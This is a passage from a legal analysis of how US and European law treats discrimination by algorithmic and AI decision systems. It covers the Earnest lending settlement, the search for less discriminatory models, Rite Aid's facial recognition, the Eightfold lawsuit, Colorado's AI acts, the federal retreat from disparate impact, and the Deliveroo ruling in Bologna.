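The Massachusetts consumer protection statute, Chapter 93A, prohibits unfair and deceptive trade practices. The state used it against Earnest in two ways. For the Cohort Default Rate and the immigration rule, it argued that Earnest had violated Chapter 93A by violating the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. This argument still depends on a discrimination statute, and the Justice Department now denies that the Act covers disparate impact.

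Under the other route, the state alleged that using the models without reasonable measures against fair lending risks, including testing, was itself unfair or deceptive. It also alleged that Earnest had advertised its lending technology, so consumers reasonably expected it to have proper safeguards. On this theory, a lender could break the law by failing to test a model, even if nobody could prove that the model had caused a disparity.

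A court might not have accepted that. In the SafeRent case, Judge Kelley dismissed claims under the same statute because the tenants had not alleged conduct that was egregious enough. The state had a better argument against Earnest, since Massachusetts courts look for conduct that comes close to violating some established legal standard, and lenders have known about fair lending law for decades. But Earnest denied the allegations.

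Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the Cohort Default Rate, school rank and the immigration rule. It must test its models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also appoint an oversight team, keep an inventory of its models with their training data and test results, and retain records of each algorithmic decision for four years. After a first compliance report, it must report to the state annually for three years.

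These duties would make a future case much easier to prove, because the state can ask for the underlying data. Unlike the Justice Department's settlement with Meta, the settlement doesn't set a maximum disparity. Removing two variables doesn't guarantee a more equal result either. A lender has to build other models and compare them to find out how much of a disparity is avoidable.

### Three models with nearly the same accuracy

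Two models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Many applicants fall close to the line between approval and rejection, and small choices in training, such as which inputs to include or which random starting point to use, change which of them are approved. Models can also make identical predictions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made the same prediction in every case, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

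Suppose a lender tests three models on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black. Each model approves the people it predicts will repay, and its accuracy is the share of borrowers it classifies correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | White borrowers approved | Black borrowers approved | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| B | 89.8% | 590 | 490 | 0.83 |
| C | 87.0% | 570 | 540 | 0.95 |

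Model B approves 70 more Black borrowers than A and 10 fewer white ones. It could do this by changing only 80 decisions, correcting 38 of A's mistakes and making 42 new ones. If so, the net increase of four mistakes has a standard error of about √80 ≈ 9, so it could easily be chance. Model C makes 60 more mistakes than A. If C changes 150 decisions, the standard error is about √150 ≈ 12, so the loss of accuracy is almost certainly real.

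Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a loan that defaults usually costs a lender much more than a good loan earns. The figures for B are consistent with 32 more approved borrowers who default and only 28 more who repay. B would then be less profitable than A, which would give the lender a good reason to refuse it that accuracy alone does not. A plaintiff who relied on the accuracy column would have picked the wrong measure. The lender should compare models on expected losses, and would have to show that its estimates are sound.

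The law does not specify exactly how much a lender must give up. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) describes the alternative as one that serves the firm's goals equally well, and C would not meet that description. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) found the official guidance less clear. Courts don't expect firms to bear significant costs, but firms cannot dismiss an alternative merely because it costs something. The federal housing department stressed the first point in 2020 and the second in 2023.

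### How long to keep searching

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model will often exist, unless a company has already happened upon the least discriminatory one. Finding that one is hard, but finding an improvement almost always takes only "some effort". The paper concludes that companies should have to search for alternatives rather than wait for a plaintiff to produce one.

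Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule to answer sceptics who object that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be slightly fairer. If training another model costs c, and reducing the disparity by one unit is worth b, the company can stop once the expected reduction from one more model is c / b or less. For example, if training costs $500 and the company values each percentage point of reduction at $50,000, it can stop when another model is expected to reduce the gap by 0.01 percentage points or less. The company cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so Hays and colleagues' algorithm calculates an upper limit on it from the models already trained. The company could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

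In tests of the method on public credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. In several tests, the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models. On this evidence, lenders cannot plausibly claim that a basic search is too expensive.

However, these results come from retraining models with the same randomized procedure. When that stops producing gains, a company may still find larger ones by changing the inputs, the data or the outcome that the model predicts. The rule also requires a dollar value for reducing the disparity, but no statute sets one, so a company can choose a low value and stop searching almost at once.

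A lender could probably run a similar search on a language-model agent by varying its instructions or underlying model and giving every version the same test applications. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used conventional prediction models.

### Who runs the search at a lender

Lenders have been doing some of this for years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about it. All the interviewees at regulated lenders described a fair lending unit. Most of those who discussed search methods said their firms removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best.

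The fair lending unit can recommend a model, but business executives generally decide whether to use it, and many tolerate almost no loss of performance. One vendor described modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. In the example above, those modellers would reject B over a difference too small to detect with the test data. Another interviewee pointed out that firms let models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining them, but refuse to accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

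Fear of disparate-treatment claims also makes bias harder to correct. Many lenders withhold race data from the people who build their models, and some withhold the test results too. An engineer said that modellers "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. One bank lets modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limits how many times they can run it, so that they cannot infer the race data from its results. Lenders often have to estimate race themselves, typically from names and addresses.

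Black and colleagues found that examinations by regulators drove this work much more than private lawsuits did. Bank examiners can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for one. Companies that only sell credit scores fall outside the lending regime that Black and colleagues describe. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its lending rules in 2026, so lenders may now have less reason to keep searching. Duties like Earnest's partly replace that pressure, but each applies to only one company and lasts only a few years.

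### Rite Aid's false matches

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in its stores to look for people it had linked to shoplifting or other trouble. The software compared shoppers' faces with a database of photos and alerted staff to matches. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), the system often flagged the wrong people, particularly women and people of colour. The FTC sued Rite Aid and settled with it in December 2023. The system produced thousands of false matches, according to Law360's *FTC Places 5-Year Ban On Rite Aid Using AI Facial Recognition Software* (2023).

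The disparity could have arisen because the software made more errors on some groups, because Rite Aid used it on some groups more often, or both. *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), by the privacy organization EPIC, noted that the company had used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where white people were not the largest group. Rite Aid had also never assessed the software's accuracy or bias.

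A high accuracy figure would not have shown that most alerts were correct or that errors affected Black and white shoppers equally. Suppose 10,000 people visit a group of stores, half of them white and half Black, and five are in the database. The system recognizes four of the five. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of white visitors and 0.3% of Black visitors, or about 5 and 15 people. It classifies 99.8% of visitors correctly, yet 20 of its 24 alerts are false, and 15 of those 20 involve Black shoppers.

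### The unfairness test applied

The unfairness test has three parts: injury, avoidability and benefits. The injury in the Rite Aid case was serious. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of friends and family, and called the police to remove them, according to the complaint as summarized in ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*.

Customers could hardly have avoided this. Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and discouraged employees from doing so. Even a customer who knew could have prevented a false match only by shopping elsewhere.

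Rite Aid's best argument was that preventing theft can keep prices down and stores open. But the relevant comparison is between the system as Rite Aid ran it and the same system with reasonable safeguards. Testing the software, rejecting poor photos and training staff would probably have preserved most of the benefit and prevented many of the false accusations. This reasoning resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative, except that the safeguards have to reduce total injury rather than the gap between groups.

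This test does not require the injured person to belong to a protected group. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) describes two main charges, improper use of facial recognition and weak information security, and neither was a discrimination claim. A white man whom the system wrongly flagged would have suffered the same kind of injury. The racial pattern mattered because it made the harm easier to foresee and worse for some customers. This approach also fills a gap, because the federal law on public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and theatres but not most shops.

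Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for five years. After that, it needs a monitoring program to address the risks if it wants to use such a system for certain purposes, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Progressive Grocer reports that the company disputed the facial recognition allegations.

### Whether discrimination can be an unfair practice

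The CFPB enforces a nearly identical unfairness test against financial companies. In March 2022 it told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice even outside lending, for example when a bank decides who can open an account. Business groups sued, and in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023) a federal judge in Texas set the instruction aside. The judge held that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to give the agency so much power. The agency's founding statute also mentions unfair practices and discrimination separately, which suggests that Congress considered them different.

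The practical worry behind this reading is that an agency that could call any disparity unfair would choose for itself which traits to protect and which defences to allow companies. Discrimination statutes already specify both. The Federal Trade Commission Act partly guards against this by barring the Commission from using public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair. The Commission therefore cannot condemn a disparity simply because it conflicts with the policy behind civil rights law.

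Supporters of the broader reading reply that the test is based on injury and makes no exception for discriminatory injuries. A family charged more for a car loan because of its race has lost money and could not easily have avoided the loss. Consumer law already overlaps with many other statutes. Fraud, for example, can be both a deceptive practice and a crime. The Texas ruling concerned the CFPB's powers, so it does not bind the FTC or the states.

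The reply works well for Rite Aid, where safeguards could have prevented the errors that harmed customers. It works less well for a lending model, A, that predicts accurately but approves fewer Black applicants. If the lender could have used another model, B, at no extra cost, A's benefits do not justify the additional rejections. But B also rejects some white borrowers whom A accepts, and their injury counts under the unfairness test too. The reason to give special weight to the gap between groups has to come from discrimination law. Massachusetts could rely on such a law for the Cohort Default Rate, so that part of its case is more conventional than the part about testing.

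The FTC has given up disparate-impact cases, but it could still sue over a system like Rite Aid's, because an untested system that leads staff to accuse innocent people is unfair even if its errors fall equally on everyone. It seems unlikely to build a case around the racial pattern of those errors. States are freer to do so, and Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the Earnest settlement as an example of states acting while federal enforcement declines. A case can also rest on deception, as in the District of Columbia claim that Meta misdescribed how it chose ads.

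### Kistler v. Eightfold and the hidden score

All these theories require information that the people affected rarely have. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, job applicants who are suing the hiring vendor Eightfold, are trying to get some of it through credit-reporting law. According to the complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, the company gathers data about applicants from employers and online sources, runs it through its own large language model, and scores each person from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". The complaint also alleges that employers typically look only at highly ranked candidates and that applicants cannot see or correct the reports. The case is one of the few in this area that directly involve a language model, although the model scores people rather than running the whole recruitment process.

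Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a "consumer report" includes information about someone's character or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in employment decisions. A company is a reporting agency if, for a fee, it regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply these reports to others. If Eightfold fits the definition, applicants are entitled to disclosures and a way to dispute mistakes. They would not have to prove bias, and damages for a wilful violation run from $100 to $1,000, as National Law Review notes.

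Eightfold says it only makes software that employers use internally to analyze information applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Whether Eightfold counts as a background-check company may depend on where the data comes from. It looks like an ordinary software supplier if its software reads only the CV that an applicant sent to that employer, but much more like a background-check company if the software adds outside profiles or data from other employers. The CFPB drew a similar distinction in guidance it issued in 2024 and withdrew in 2025. A federal judge heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026 but had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) was published.

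If the plaintiffs won, an applicant could find out that Eightfold had scored them 2 out of 5, perhaps because it had the wrong employment history, and get the error corrected. But one person's report, like Mikhail Arroyo's file at CoreLogic, would not show whether older or Black applicants generally receive lower scores.

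## Colorado's AI law and the attack on liability without intent

In the cases so far, plaintiffs and regulators had to apply general laws to AI systems. In 2024 Colorado passed a law aimed at discrimination by such systems. The AI company xAI and the federal government challenged it in court, and the state replaced it with a narrower act before anyone had enforced it. Meanwhile, federal agencies were removing disparate impact from their own rules, arguing that liability without intent pushes companies to make decisions based on race.

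### The duty of care in the 2024 act

Colorado's first act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" systems, those that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination included unlawful "impact" as well as unlawful treatment, so a company could breach the duty without meaning to disadvantage anyone. Deployers also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year and let people appeal unfavourable decisions. A company that took the prescribed steps was presumed to have used reasonable care.

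The duty resembled negligence law more than disparate impact, because it concerned a company's precautions rather than its results. For the recruiting agent that favours short commutes, a Title VII claim would start from the disparity this preference caused, whereas under the 2024 act Colorado's attorney general could have asked what the employer had done about a foreseeable risk. An employer that had never compared the agent's results by race would have struggled to defend itself. One that had made the comparison and stopped the agent from using commuting distance would probably have complied, even if a smaller gap remained.

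Massachusetts made a similar argument about Earnest's untested lending models, but had to base the duty on a general consumer statute, whereas Colorado's act stated the duty explicitly. But only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under it.

### The suit by xAI

The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In April, xAI asked a federal court to block it. The act's duties for developers could have applied to xAI because of its models. The federal government intervened on xAI's side on 24 April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

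The Justice Department alleged that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause in two ways. The act required AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, which in the department's view forced them to discriminate by race and sex. It also exempted some uses of AI meant to advance diversity.

The first claim seems to overstate what the act required. The act called for reasonable care, which does not guarantee equal results, and a developer could have complied by testing its system, correcting faulty data and warning customers about its limits. The exemption was easier to attack. The act's definition of discrimination excluded using AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A company could therefore consider race for those purposes, but not for others, without risking liability under the act. Other discrimination laws would still have applied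 in both cases.

*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement on 27 April. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case continues and does not decide who is right. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which does not repeal the old act, SB 24-205, until 1 January 2027. The old act therefore formally remained law after its June start date. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the old act over the summer.

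The lawsuit continued after Colorado repealed the act it challenged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the new law, SB 26-189, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described it as continuing in October. The federal government's equal protection argument is much weaker against SB 26-189 because the new law has no general duty to prevent disparate impact and no exemption for diversity. Even so, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned the repealed act.

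### Notices, records and human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out the new duties, which apply to technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Consequential decisions can include those about jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. The output must be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. A recruiting agent that chooses whom to invite would easily qualify, but Meta's ad delivery would not, because the act excludes advertising.

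A vendor must tell deployers the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and how to monitor it. The deployer must notify people that it uses the technology, which it can do through a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the technology's role. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The person can then ask to have inaccurate data corrected and for human review. Vendors and deployers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

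These rights have limited value for an applicant whom the recruiting agent rejected over a long commute. The applicant could learn that the agent used address data and get a wrong address corrected. But the right to correction does not extend to scores or predictions, and the act does not entitle the applicant to know how the agent treated other people. The employer does not have to find out either. It must keep the records needed to show compliance with the act, but these need not include selection rates by race. The version number may be the most useful item in a lawsuit, since an expert who wants to test the agent has to know which version rejected the plaintiff.

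The human reviewer must have training and the power to override the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and must not default to the system's output. Someone who approves recommendations within seconds would fail this standard. But the deployer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and employers that receive thousands of applications will rely on that qualification. And a reviewer who sees one application at a time may correct a misread employment date without noticing that the agent regularly scores a protected group lower.

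Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. When a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it, though the attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. This provision expires in 2030. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post, which suggests there will be few cases. People can still bring claims under existing law, and a company cannot defend itself by showing that it complied with the act or that software made the decision.

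The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. It promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". This promise concerns failures to give notices or keep records, so it would not stop anyone from bringing a discrimination claim over unintended harm. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the promise would not bind the office later. The Chamber also wanted at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations, and a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

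### How the new act divides fault

SB 26-189 leaves the meaning of discrimination to existing state law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, so whether a claimant has to prove intent depends on that law. The new act adds that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" in a discrimination case if the technology materially influenced the decision.

Workday has argued for years that a vendor in its position is not a proper defendant under federal law. A vendor in Colorado could try a similar argument, because the act creates no new private right to sue and the word "may" could merely acknowledge liability that already exists. But the act is probably better read as making vendors proper defendants, because another clause refers to "liability under this section", which would make little sense if the section created none.

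The court must then divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. The act doesn't define fault, which makes this rule hard to apply to disparate impact, a form of liability that doesn't depend on fault. One solution is to measure how much of the disparity each company caused.

Suppose a Denver employer uses a vendor's screening agent, and a court awards a group of rejected Black applicants $100,000. The vendor's model penalizes gaps in employment, and the employer has added a preference for graduates of certain universities. Experts rerun the agent with and without each feature and compare the selection rates of white and Black applicants:

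| Features switched on | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| Vendor's penalty only | 8 points |
| Employer's preference only | 4 points |
| Both | 16 points |

The two features do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. If the experts add the vendor's penalty first, it accounts for 8 points. If they add it second, it accounts for 16 − 4 = 12. The average is 10 of the 16 points, or 62.5%, so the vendor would owe $62,500 and the employer $37,500.

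The act does not require this method, and a judge could also consider how each company behaved. The employer's share should rise if the vendor had warned customers against adding a university preference, and the vendor's share should rise if it had known about the effect of its penalty and hidden it. The vendor is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. If the employer had used the agent to pick tenants for a block of flats, a purpose the vendor had never offered it for, the employer would bear all the fault.

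The act also limits what the two companies can arrange by contract. If the employer had promised to reimburse the vendor for any discrimination claims, that promise would be void to the extent that it covered the vendor's own conduct, so the vendor could not recover its $62,500. Vendors with more bargaining power than their customers therefore lose an easy way to pass on the cost, though they can still insure against it. A vendor that has supplied the required documentation can also enforce a customer's promise to cover claims from uses the vendor never intended.

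Dividing fault could leave applicants without full compensation. Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the full amount from either defendant. The new act does not create that right, though existing law may provide it in some cases. Where no such right exists, applicants whose employer went bankrupt would receive only the vendor's $62,500 share.

A landlord might instead connect a general-purpose language model to its inbox and let the model choose tenants. The act excludes conversational technology if nobody marketed or configured it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids such use. The exclusion would not help this landlord, who configured the model to make such decisions. The model's provider, however, never offered it for choosing tenants and may not know it is being used that way. The landlord would probably bear all the liability, even though the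 criteria came mostly from the model.

### Federal agencies drop disparate impact

The federal retreat from disparate-impact liability began in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directs agencies to eliminate this liability as far as possible (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). An executive order can change which cases federal agencies bring, but it cannot amend a statute or bind a court. Job applicants must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but they can then sue even if the agency does nothing.

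In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination by recipients of federal funds. This repeal has more effect than the others because private parties already could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which leaves nobody to enforce the rule once an agency drops it. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and will no longer treat school policies as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). If a school district's software passed over Black pupils for an advanced program without anyone intending it, the department would no longer act.

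On 14 January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed repealing its housing rule, which would leave courts to interpret the Fair Housing Act. It is unclear whether HUD has completed the repeal. HUD said that its rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups. That is hard to reconcile with the CoreLogic case, in which the Second Circuit applied the rule's test and the plaintiffs lost because they could not prove causation.

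Repealing the rule would not end private housing claims, because the Supreme Court based its 2015 ruling in *Inclusive Communities* on the statute. Landlords therefore still have to check their policies for discriminatory effects, as *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (Kelly, 2026) advises. Without the rule, though, each court would have to work out the details of the test itself, and plaintiffs might face different versions in different regions.

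In lending, the CFPB's new rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has applied since July 2026. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the rule removes disparate-impact liability and prohibits some lending programs designed to help disadvantaged groups. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, which had covered lenders that chose not to market to Black communities. Before the change, the ban would have been a natural basis for a claim against a lender whose automated ads skipped Black neighbourhoods.

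The CFPB's rule could matter more than HUD's repeal because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact. Lenders can now cite the rule as well as the fact that the statute doesn't mention disparate impact. But after *Loper Bright*, courts have to decide for themselves what Congress meant, and they could still read the statute as the CFPB used to. Mortgage applicants can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans but not student loans like those in the Earnest case.

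The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October to overturn all three changes. It was the second suit challenging the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If they win, the old rule would again apply to lenders, though a later court could still hold that the statute does not support the old rule.

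On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion on employment discrimination under Title VII. The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and Mobley's case against Workday has continued. But the opinion gives employers a detailed argument they can repeat in court.

### The constitutional argument

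The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the rule that government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. The Office argues that because almost every hiring criterion affects some groups more than others, an employer that fears a lawsuit will watch its racial results and adjust its decisions to improve them. Its example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded a promotion exam. The Supreme Court decided that case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to face it.

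Two later rulings strengthen the argument. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions and required an exceptionally strong justification for racial classifications. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it held that the Voting Rights Act's results test imposes liability only when there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office would read Title VII the same way to avoid a conflict with the Constitution. Disparate impact would remain as a way to "smoke out" employers who probably intended to discriminate.

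The Office derives three limits from this. An employer needs to show only that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that this particular practice caused the disparity. The plaintiff must also offer an alternative that works equally well, including on cost, and the employer wins if the point is reasonably debatable.

On this reading, the company in the recruiting example would win. Its records showed that people with long commutes left sooner, so favouring short commutes is rational. Dropping commuting distance closed most of the gap but slightly lowered the share of hires who stayed a year, so it is not an equally effective alternative. Almost any predictive criterion that a learning system selects would pass.

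Looking for hidden intent also fits AI agents badly. If an agent finds a proxy for race by itself, there may be no hidden motive to discover. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's view, rejected applicants would then have no claim under Title VII, no matter how large the disparity was or how little the company gained from it.

The Office has a fairer complaint about the cost of proving that a test is valid. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study of whether a selection procedure predicts job performance, and small employers may struggle to provide them. The complaint is weaker for a vendor that sells one screening agent to hundreds of employers, because it can spread the cost of a study among them. If employers no longer need such studies, they have less reason to check whether an agent's predictions are wrong.

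The opinion does not cover claims under the separate age discrimination statute. The Office explains that age, unlike race, does not trigger the strictest constitutional review. Its argument therefore does not apply to Mobley's age claim. It should not apply to disability claims either, since disability does not trigger that level of review.

### The text of 1991 and corrections before use

The strongest argument against the Office's position is the wording of Title VII. The 1991 amendments require the employer to "demonstrate" business necessity, and the statute defines that word to include the burden of persuasion. A presumption that a practice is job-related would shift that burden to the plaintiff. The Office's examples of practices that deserve the presumption include aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, which Duke Power failed to justify in *Griggs*. The narrower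 remedies for disparate impact are also hard to explain if disparate impact is only a way of proving intent.

The Office has better support for its claim that an alternative must be equally effective. The 1991 text requires courts to use the concept of an alternative practice as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, which excludes that decision's requirement of equal effectiveness. But employers still have some authority in *Watson*, decided a year earlier, where four justices treated cost and other burdens as relevant.

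Clear wording may not be enough to protect the claim. Congress rewrote the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that plaintiffs would not have to prove intent, and the Supreme Court still narrowed the results test in *Callais*. Defenders of Title VII can reply that its 1991 text sets out who must prove what at each step, while the voting law's test is much vaguer. That difference is real, but it is unclear whether the current Court would find it sufficient.

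The Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* provides another reply. The Court acknowledged that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. It addressed them by requiring proof of causation and giving defendants room to explain their policies. It did not require plaintiffs to show that intentional discrimination was likely, and it said that being aware of race while choosing a race-neutral solution is not automatically unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the same safeguards but reads them as supporting a much lower bar for employers.

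The dispute matters most when a company corrects a model before using it, which *Ricci* seems to allow. Unlike New Haven, a company that tests two versions of its recruiting agent and launches the one with the smaller gap between groups takes nothing away from anyone, and it then applies the same criteria to every applicant.

The Office would object that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites, among other authorities, Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. That dissent is not binding, though a future majority could adopt its view.

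A company's legal risk probably depends on how it makes the correction. If engineers discover that managers gave Black employees unfairly low marks and remove those marks from the training data, they make the model more accurate, which they would have good reason to do even if no law mentioned disparate impact. If they instead keep changing inputs until the ratio of selection rates reaches exactly 0.80, that looks more like aiming for a racial outcome, and the Office's worry about pressure on employers is reasonable. Choosing between two equally accurate models falls in between. The Office says that refusing an equally effective alternative can suggest intentional discrimination, so it would be odd to punish a company for accepting one.

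The Office says that white and male applicants can also bring disparate-impact claims. It relies on *Griggs* and on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a Supreme Court ruling on disparate treatment. A company that tests an agent's results should therefore check every group's selection rate.

### Rules in other states

States can keep disparate-impact liability in their own laws whatever federal agencies decide, unless Congress or a court displaces those laws. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in areas including housing, lending and employment. The Earnest settlement shows what one such office can obtain.

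Texas took the opposite approach to Colorado's 2024 act. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone does not prove that intent, so the recruiting agent's ratio of 0.60 would not establish a violation. The act therefore adds little for people harmed by unintentional discrimination, but they can still bring disparate-impact claims under Texas's ordinary employment statute and Title VII.

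An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, also effective from January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for such a group. An employer whose recruiting agent relied on home addresses would risk liability under both provisions, and nobody would have to prove that the employer intended the result.

New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that spell out disparate-impact liability under its Law Against Discrimination and apply it to automated tools. The rules are broader than the Illinois amendment because they cover housing and lending as well as jobs. California's employment regulations treat some vendors as employers' agents and require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, which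 gives California employers a reason to test their AI agents that Colorado's new act does not provide.

Connecticut's new AI law began to apply on 1 October 2026. According to Mills, employers must disclose whether AI played a part in layoffs when they give the advance notice of mass job cuts required by federal law. Workers who suspect that software selected older employees for dismissal would learn from the notice that AI was involved, but they would still need the ages of those dismissed and those kept on.

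## Deliveroo in Bologna: an unexplained ranking under European equality law

In the United States, people who blame an algorithm for discrimination usually have to prove a disparity with data that the company holds. In the European Union, a claimant needs only facts that suggest discrimination, and the company then has to prove that there was none. On 31 December 2020, an Italian court applied this rule to a ranking algorithm in a case against the food delivery company Deliveroo. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) calls the decision probably the first European ruling on algorithmic discrimination. Deliveroo's system was a simple score, so applying the ruling to a language-model agent is an inference.

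### How the ranking allocated shifts

Every Monday, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book work sessions for the following week. The 15% with the best statistics could start booking at 11 a.m. and the next 25% at 3 p.m. Everyone else had to wait until 5 p.m. and choose from what was left.

The statistics combined two scores, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. Participation measured how often the rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. The app checked riders' locations, and they could log in only from inside the delivery zone.

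Antonio Prisco, a rider, told the court, the Tribunale di Bologna, that the first group could book up to 40 hours a week, the second 13 to 17 and the third only one or two. A rider who dropped from the second group to the third could therefore lose more than ten hours of work a week. Prisco had dropped that far after late cancellations lowered his reliability score from 86% to 81%.

Deliveroo denied that late cancellations affected the statistics. But it warned riders on its website that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice might lower their statistics, because the day would then count among the 14 used in the calculation. Its only witness conceded that late cancellation could affect participation. The court considered that Deliveroo had to explain how it calculated the scores, because it held the information, but Deliveroo never did. The court found that late cancellation could lower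 at least the participation score, whatever the rider's reason for cancelling.

### The effect on strikers

Three trade unions brought the case. A rider who went on strike and missed a booked session got a lower reliability score. Deliveroo replied that strikers could log in and refuse every order, but they would have had to travel to their work zone to do that. Cancelling a day ahead would have protected their scores, but it would also have given Deliveroo time to replace them.

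Italian law forbids discrimination based on personal beliefs, and Italy's highest court had held that this covers union activity. Title VII has no equivalent protection. A 2019 Italian law had extended discrimination law to delivery riders, even self-employed ones, so the Bologna court did not need to decide whether they were employees.

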